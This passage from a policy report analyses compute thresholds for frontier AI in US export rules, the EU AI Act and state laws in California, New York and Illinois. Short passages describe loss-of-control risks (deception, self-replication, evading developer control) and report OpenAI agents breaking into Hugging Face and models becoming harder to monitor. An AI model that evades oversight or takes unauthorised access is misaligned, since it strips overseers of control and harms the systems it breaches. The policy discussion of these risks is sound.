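2. Set a threshold for each indicator, and compare the evidence with it.
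3. When an indicator passes its threshold, consider responses prepared in advance, from tighter controls on laboratory materials to limits on publishing weights.

Closed models provide an early warning because open ones have tended to reach the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models catch up 12 months later. If officials need four months to confirm the danger and ten more to write a rule, the rule comes two months too late, because people have already copied the open models' weights and no government can recall them.

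The option to restrict is therefore useful only if the government can act before it expires, and NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor and respond to many of the risks. Waiting also risks a harmful release, which a government can't undo, whereas it can lift an unnecessary ban. NTIA's best answer was that a ban would certainly sacrifice research and other benefits, while the harm it might prevent was uncertain.

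The agency also found problems with the order's numerical thresholds only nine months after it was issued. Meta's Llama 3 8B had 8 billion parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model, but on several tests it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which had enough. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA expected better algorithms and chips to eventually make any numerical measure outdated, and recommended using computation only as a first filter. Its list of ten factors for a fuller definition includes the model's data, range of tasks, measured abilities and number of users.

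A footnote in NTIA's *Glossary* calls the order's third example, the evasion of human control, "as-yet speculative" because AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and it declines to discuss the risk in any depth. A definition can include a danger before anyone can study it, but a policy that waits for evidence gives that danger little weight until the evidence arrives, which may be very late if capabilities jump.

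### A licence to export a model

A new export rule used the same threshold a week before the order ended. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that this requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because BIS considered computation a reasonable proxy for performance.

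Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse a licence to others. The rule did not restrict using a model over the internet, since the weights stay on the developer's machines.

In its reasoning, BIS referred to the "constantly advancing frontier of AI development", meaning the largest and most advanced models at any given time, but the legal trigger was a fixed number. BIS hoped that a delay would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread around the world. It said only that performance "may continue" to improve, but stated more definitely that developers planned to use far larger clusters by the end of the decade.

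Open-weight models needed no licence, whatever their size. BIS cited NTIA's report for this, and export law generally doesn't control published technology anyway. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* noted a third reason, that closed models had historically been more advanced. A company might therefore need a licence to send a closed model to one customer in India, but not to publish an equally powerful open model to the whole world. NTIA had recommended keeping the option to restrict open models, but BIS didn't use it. The licence requirement would not have contained the next jump in capability if it had come from an open model.

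One threshold in the rule could rise automatically as open models were trained with more computation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS controlled a closed model that a company built by further training an open one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

If the most advanced open model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of that would be 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25, so the fixed figure would apply. If someone later published an open model that used 4 × 10^26, the limit would rise to a quarter of that, or 10^26. The fixed figure is a quarter of 10^26, so the limit starts to move only when an open model passes the rule's main threshold. A moving limit is sensible for an export control, which achieves little by restricting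 what foreigners can already download. It would be a poor way to measure danger, because a powerful open release would loosen the rule.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the main threshold would apply "initially", which suggests that BIS expected to change it. The bureau had already revised its controls on AI chips several times since October 2022.

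Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which reproduces its opening pages. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau also told its staff not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement. The licence requirement for weights therefore ended before anyone had to comply, and 10^26 was never tested as an export limit.

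### The supercomputer precedent

The computer export controls of the 1990s show in more detail what happens to a computing threshold that stays in use. The United States restricted sales of fast machines because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure engineers calculated from the machine's design.

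The limits given below for 1996 and later applied to civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries faced lower limits at first.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Engineers' workstations |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Servers with several processors |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Servers with faster processors |
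| July 1999 | 12,300 | Ordinary business servers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Ordinary business servers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Servers with the next generation of Intel chips |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Larger servers with those chips |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Linked computers, which the unit could not rate properly |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. Each limit failed for much the same reason. A machine that only weapons laboratories could afford was on general sale a few years later, and the control then hurt American sellers without keeping the technology from anyone.

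Congress made the delay worse with a 1997 law that required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those 50 or so countries. The president could raise that threshold only after a 180-day wait. In 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded it, and Apple ran advertisements joking that the government had classified the machine as a weapon.

Raising the limit could not solve the other problem, which was that MTOPS rated one machine at a time. By the late 1990s, a buyer could link dozens of ordinary computers to get the performance of a restricted one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective. Presidents raised the limit twice more, and the government kept using MTOPS until April 2006.

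The replacement, "adjusted peak performance", counts only high-precision floating-point operations, in trillions per second. It multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which handle lists of numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for other processors. Under the first limit of 0.75, a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion. The new unit distinguished specialised machines from common ones better, but the government has had to keep raising this limit too.

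The 10^26 threshold counts all the operations in a training run, so a developer cannot avoid it by spreading the work over many small machines. The Commerce Department removed a similar loophole from the order's test for clusters when it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

Like the old export limits on supercomputers, the threshold covers more systems as computing gets cheaper. It is also a looser proxy than MTOPS was, because a computer's speed was close to what export officials cared about. The supercomputer limits went wrong mostly by covering machines that had become ordinary, but a limit on training computation can also miss dangerous models.

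The supercomputer controls lasted long enough for officials to see that the unit of measurement didn't work, but they took more than five years after the auditors' report to replace it. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department change the unit at any time, but the order lasted less than 15 months. Its 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, relies on a classified test instead.

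## The EU AI Act: "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk"

A new president revoked Executive Order 14110. The EU's computing threshold is harder to remove because it is part of the AI Act, a regulation that only the EU's legislators can repeal. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and never mentions AGI. Its heaviest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines this category by comparison with the best existing models and by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and officials can also add individual models.

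None of this was in the first draft, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. That draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a program for ranking job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. But a model that can draft contracts and debug software has no single purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who traced the origins of several legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, report that ChatGPT's success in late 2022 forced policymakers to address such models.

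The Council, which represents the member states' governments, used the term "general purpose AI systems" in its position of December 2022, while the European Parliament preferred "foundation model" in June 2023. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the Parliament wanted public disclosures about every foundation model, but the Council favoured a code of conduct because it feared for emerging European firms. The Commission proposed heavier obligations for models with high-impact capabilities. The compromise of December 2023 adopted similar tiers and the term "general-purpose AI model".

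The definition changed along with the name. Under the Parliament's definition, a foundation model had to be trained on broad data. The final text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example. A model that became equally general by some other method would still count, so the final definition is more technology-neutral.

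Negotiators clearly wanted the rules to last. In *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2024), a January 2024 note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council's presidency explained that 10^25 was higher than the Parliament had wanted and lower than the Council's own 10^26. It stressed that the Commission "will be obliged to adapt the threshold" as algorithms and hardware improve. In Recital 111, one of the Act's opening explanatory paragraphs, the legislators call 10^25 an "initial" threshold and describe computation as one of the relevant approximations of capability "at the time of entry into force", which leaves room for better ones.

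Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, went further in August 2026. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* quotes her as saying that "Europe anticipated this development" and had established a "durable framework". Her statement is weaker evidence than the recital because she was defending a law that had already passed.

### How a model enters the category

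Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is nearly the same as the British definition of frontier AI and leaves the same questions open, but the EU has given the Commission power to answer them and has set a computing threshold to use in the meantime.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption holds until somebody disproves it, so the Commission doesn't have to test the model first. The count is cumulative, and under Recital 111 it includes the computation for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run. *Legal Considerations* points out that passing the EU's threshold is sufficient but not necessary for classification as a systemic-risk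 model, whereas the American reporting duty applied to a general-purpose model only if it passed the American threshold.

Under Article 52, the "provider", meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A provider can learn very early that a model will meet the compute threshold, because developers have to plan training and allocate computing resources in advance (Recital 112).

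The provider may contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification. It has to show that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. If they don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the category.

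The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training computation. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider may ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

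Once a model is in the category, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

### Two models, two procedures

Suppose one company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training computation is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is mediocre for its time. Another company trains a model with only 50 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because of better data and methods, this smaller model equals the best in the world.

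| | Larger, mediocre model | Smaller, highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The company, by notifying the Commission | In law the company; in practice probably the scientific panel or the Commission |
| Deadline for that step | Two weeks after the company knows the run will pass 10^25 | Two weeks for the company, if it accepts that its model matches the best; none for the panel or the Commission |
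| Who has to make the case | The company, to get the model out of the category | The Commission, to bring it in |
| Result if nobody makes a case | The extra duties apply | The extra duties don't apply |

If the company with the larger model reserves its chips on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before the model is finished. This gives officials early warning but makes the presumption harder to contest. The company's best argument is that its model is weaker than the leading ones, but with no model to test yet, it would have to rely on forecasts or on results from similar models. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply and does not suspend the classification while the company waits.

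The company with the smaller model also has a duty to notify the Commission, because high-impact capabilities put a model in the category at any level of computation. But while no official test for these capabilities exists, the company can easily deny that its model has them. Suppose that it releases the model on 1 June without notifying the Commission, that the panel sends an alert on 1 August, and that the Commission gathers information and designates the model on 1 December. Customers would have used one of the world's most capable models for six months before the systemic-risk duties applied. Article 52 has no deadline that would force the Commission to act sooner.

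The smaller model might also pass 10^25 if its training computation were counted properly. If its developer trained it on text that a larger model had generated for the purpose, the count should include the computation used to generate that text, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did.

### Changing the number

Most of the Act can change only through the full legislative procedure. The compute threshold is one of the exceptions, according to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions (2025). Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. With drafting and consultation, a change would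 probably take most of a year.

The Commission may change the computing threshold and also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. It is less clear whether it could drop computation altogether, because Article 51(3) lets it "amend" thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks, and neither verb clearly allows it to replace one with the other. The Commerce Department had more freedom under the American executive order, but the Commission's power is more secure. It lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

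Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose, which the American order never settled. The EU's purpose is fairly clear. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", which means it has to rise over time.

### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't specify how general a model must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the obligations took effect, provides a test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright. The threshold for systemic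 risk is 100 times higher.

The Commission chose 10^23 as typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens by the usual formula (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13). The consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

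Both parts of the test are only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets both, because it produces text, but the Commission would not classify it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. An unusually general model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would still qualify. The guidelines call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but the most suitable one "at present". A footnote adds that the Commission may use benchmarks in future.

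The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it can rewrite them without a delegated act. Adams, in his part of the Aspen Digital collection, considers this arrangement more "future-proof" but less certain for companies. He also doubts that updates will come fast enough, and expects the guidance to lag slightly behind the leading models. He notes that the Commission never explained what "competently" means, although a model must perform its tasks competently to count as general-purpose.

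### How many models exceed 10^25

In December 2024 the Commission said that "a handful" of companies were developing systemic-risk models and that training a model at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above the threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection is right, the EU's presumption will cover hundreds of models by 2030 unless the Commission raises the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, and a complete list would make such estimates unnecessary.

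*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using computation to pick out a much smaller group, the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It argues that a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would be harder to maintain as algorithms improve. The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

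Ansari reports that they proposed raising the threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews. The computation used for frontier models doubles every six months, so it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, and the duties for model providers took effect 20 months later, in August 2025. By then, the threshold would have had to be ten times higher to keep pace with frontier models.

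Erben and colleagues still consider computation the best proxy available before a model's release, but they say its link with capability is weakening. Developers now get much of their models' improvement from synthetic data, from self-play (in which a model learns from its own attempts) and from computation used when the model runs. Frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one, and it is unclear how to count the computation when a developer merges several models. They add that the field was changing so fast that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

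In the version of the Act current at 27 July 2026, the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25, and by late November there was no sign of a delegated act from the Commission to change it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act that July and postponed the rules for high-risk uses. There is an argument for keeping the old threshold. If it is too low, it burdens companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but they can contest the classification. Raising it too far would remove models from the category that the Commission would then have to bring back individually.

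### Poor measure or mere presumption?

Maldonado accepts that a few exceptionally capable models need special rules but sees "no strong technical basis" for any of the computing thresholds now in law. The Council's note supports her on the EU's figure, which was a compromise between two negotiating positions. She also points out that developers can train a small model on a large model's outputs, or remove parameters from the large model, and keep much of its capability at a fraction of the cost. Two equally capable models may then be subject to different rules.

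Lenhart's objection is about which risks count as systemic. She cites scholars who argue that misinformation, bias, loss of privacy and displaced workers are systemic risks of all general-purpose models, regardless of the computation used to train them. But Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Algorithmic discrimination predates ChatGPT by decades, so it is unclear whether discrimination by a powerful model counts as "specific" to its capabilities. Lenhart also suspects that developers will optimise their models to stay below the 10^25 threshold instead of making them safer.

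The usual defence of the 10^25 threshold is that it creates only a presumption, which a company can rebut, and that the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Maldonado herself credits the EU with defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and letting the Commission update its thresholds, and she recommends that the United States also adopt a dynamic definition.

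These procedures are a good answer to the complaint that the threshold misjudges particular models, provided that someone uses them. The Act is better at correcting the inclusion of harmless models than the omission of dangerous ones. A company with a harmless model has good reason to contest the presumption, but the developer of a small, dangerous model has no such incentive to seek a correction, so it depends on the panel or the Commission noticing the model.

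The presumption addresses Lenhart's concern less well, because a model can spread misinformation without being among the most advanced. Annex XIII partly addresses it by including the number of users among its criteria. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, develops this idea. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes the proposal as a way to measure how many people use a model, so that regulators can identify models whose widespread use could affect society.

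### Naming loss of control without naming AGI

Companies can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. It requires the developers of systemic-risk models always to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI. A company has to assess this risk for any model in the category, even if it denies that the model is AGI, though some readers would associate the risk with superintelligence. Recital 110 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* reproduces alongside the article, already mentions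 models that copy themselves or train other models.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

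For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

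The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself.

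In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares describes the incident as an example of both loss of control and cyberattack. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It did not have to decide whether the models were AGI to ask these questions.

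Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare, including how much computation they used.

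## California, New York and Illinois: frontier models in state law

Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, but laws in California, New York and Illinois now use its threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model". None of the three definitions refers to AGI or to a date. California's legislators had already borrowed the order's threshold in 2024 for Senate Bill 1047, which never became law.

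SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These were certain events causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

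### From "either" to "both"

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26-operation model would have in 2024. This second test accounted for improvements in methods, which let developers reach the same performance with less computation.

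Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost. It covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

At first this did not affect the bill's scope, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. But suppose that by 2027 the price has fallen to 60 cents per 10^18 operations, and three companies each train a model.

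| Model trained in 2027 | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $12 million, as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Inside, through the performance test | Outside, on both computation and cost |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, $90 million | Inside, through the computing test | Outside, on cost |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, $180 million | Inside | Inside |

The first model is cheap and highly capable, the kind of model the performance test was meant to catch. *Legal Considerations* points out that the May version guarded against covering too few models over time, and the final version against covering too many.

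The final bill let a state agency replace the 10^26 figure from January 2027, but the cost floor was part of the statute, so only the Legislature could change it. At the prices in the example, $100 million buys about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 would have added no newly trained models, because they would all have failed the cost test, so in practice the agency could only have made the category smaller.

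The May version kept its standard of performance at the level of 2024, so cheaper and cheaper models would have met it. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every year, about 1.6 × 10^24 operations would be enough by 2030, costing less than $1 million even at the 2027 price. A university laboratory might then have had to write a safety plan for a model that was unremarkable for its time. Developers would also have had difficulty comparing their models with the standard, because no model released in 2024 is publicly known to have used more than 10^26 operations.

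### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so risked creating "a false sense of security" about a fast-changing technology. He argued that cheaper, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

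The first objection is fair to the final bill but less so to the May version, which included a performance test that would have covered some cheaper models. The bill's opponents got that test removed. Even the May version would probably have missed specialised models, because it relied on benchmarks of general performance. The second objection makes sense for harms such as unfair lending, which depend on how a bank uses the system. It is weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since that model is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails.

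OpenAI's o1 models, which appeared around the time of the veto, supported Newsom's point about size. They improved their answers by using more computation while responding. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Nobody had shown that o1-mini was dangerous, but coding skill is useful in cyberattacks.

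Newsom agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which was close to asking for a forecast. He asked three academics to lead a group of experts, whose work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025. The report advised legislators on how to choose thresholds and left the date of AGI open.

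### What the California Report advised

Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of threshold that a law can use to select developers, based on the developer's size, the resources used to make a model (including training computation), the model's performance on tests, or its impact, such as the number of businesses that use it. They start from the principle that the threshold should match the law's purpose. For example, a legislature can protect start-ups by exempting small companies, but to prevent cyberattacks it should look at how well models find software flaws.

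They then ask how early a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them may decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues say that an earlier AI policy in New York showed this danger.

None of the four kinds of threshold meets every criterion. Developers know the amount of training computation well before they have test results, but it doesn't indicate how people will get and use the model. The report therefore advises against using training computation alone and, like NTIA, suggests using it as a first filter, if at all.

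The report is more critical of general tests of company size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a small organisation could build a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic might count as small by number of employees. A size test could also cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a draft of the report should say more about keeping definitions current. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and predicted that California's legislators would leave it out unless somebody championed it. To address legislators' fear of giving agencies too much freedom, they proposed a purpose clause, which might limit updates to the most advanced models or to those that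 substantially increase a named risk. An agency could then change the threshold without extending a law on extreme risks to ordinary chatbots.

### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which has three main definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.
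- A large frontier developer is one that has trained such a model, or begun to, and whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

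The definition of catastrophic risk is based on dangerous conduct and the number of casualties, so nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI. But it applies only to frontier models. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, too few to qualify as a frontier model, helped someone kill 60 people with a pathogen, the definition would not cover the deaths.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

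The framework must describe the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic. The Legislature set the computing threshold but left the capability thresholds to the companies. Companies can revise these much faster than a legislature could, as long as they publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. They can also choose lenient thresholds, because the act sets no standard for how strict they must be.

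SB 53 became much narrower in the Legislature, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September. Legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the computing threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of covered developers, much as Arnold and Bernardo had predicted.

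An annual review replaced that power. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it, much as the California Report advised. The department can only advise the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

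If a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations appeared in February 2027, just after the first review, the next recommendations wouldn't be due until January 2028. A bill passed that autumn would ordinarily take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the model appeared. Legislators could pass an urgent bill sooner, but SB 53 doesn't require them to act on the recommendations.

The review's stated aim is also to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This will probably mean raising the threshold as training runs grow. The aim does not cover dangerous models that are well behind the most advanced models.

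Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53, the law he signed, which also covers only models with very large training runs. The Legislature acknowledged this gap in a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law. SB 53 is also less ambitious than SB 1047, since it mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. The public has less reason to feel falsely secure because the Legislature acknowledged the gap, but SB 53 still leaves those models uncovered.

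### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a model originally had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, much as in the final SB 1047. According to Maldonado, the original definition also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment that substituted California's definition. The amendment widened the category by removing the cost minimum, but it also dropped distilled models, one of the most likely sources of cheap, highly capable AI.

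Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the bill's thresholds "materially identical" to those of California and New York.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
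| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

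*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates for the New York law, and a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists its penalties. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the Illinois dates.

The states differ more in what they require than in whom they regulate. Illinois requires audits, which California's legislators dropped. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers in New York must file disclosure statements and help pay for administering the law.

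A company can't easily avoid these duties by moving to another state. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far. If the number passes 200 by 2030, as Epoch AI's projection suggests, the revenue test will still exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties.

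### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue test is a step towards a July 2025 proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wanted rules for frontier AI to apply to large developers as companies, whichever models they build.

One argument against computing thresholds is that training computation is becoming difficult to count. If a training run fails and restarts halfway through, for example, it is unclear whether the repeated work belongs in the total. It is also unclear whether a new model trained below the threshold should count if it uses a better design invented by a covered model. Using dangerous abilities as the trigger would avoid these questions but would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

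Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, into one powerful system. A rule about how developers handle individual large models wouldn't cover these risks.

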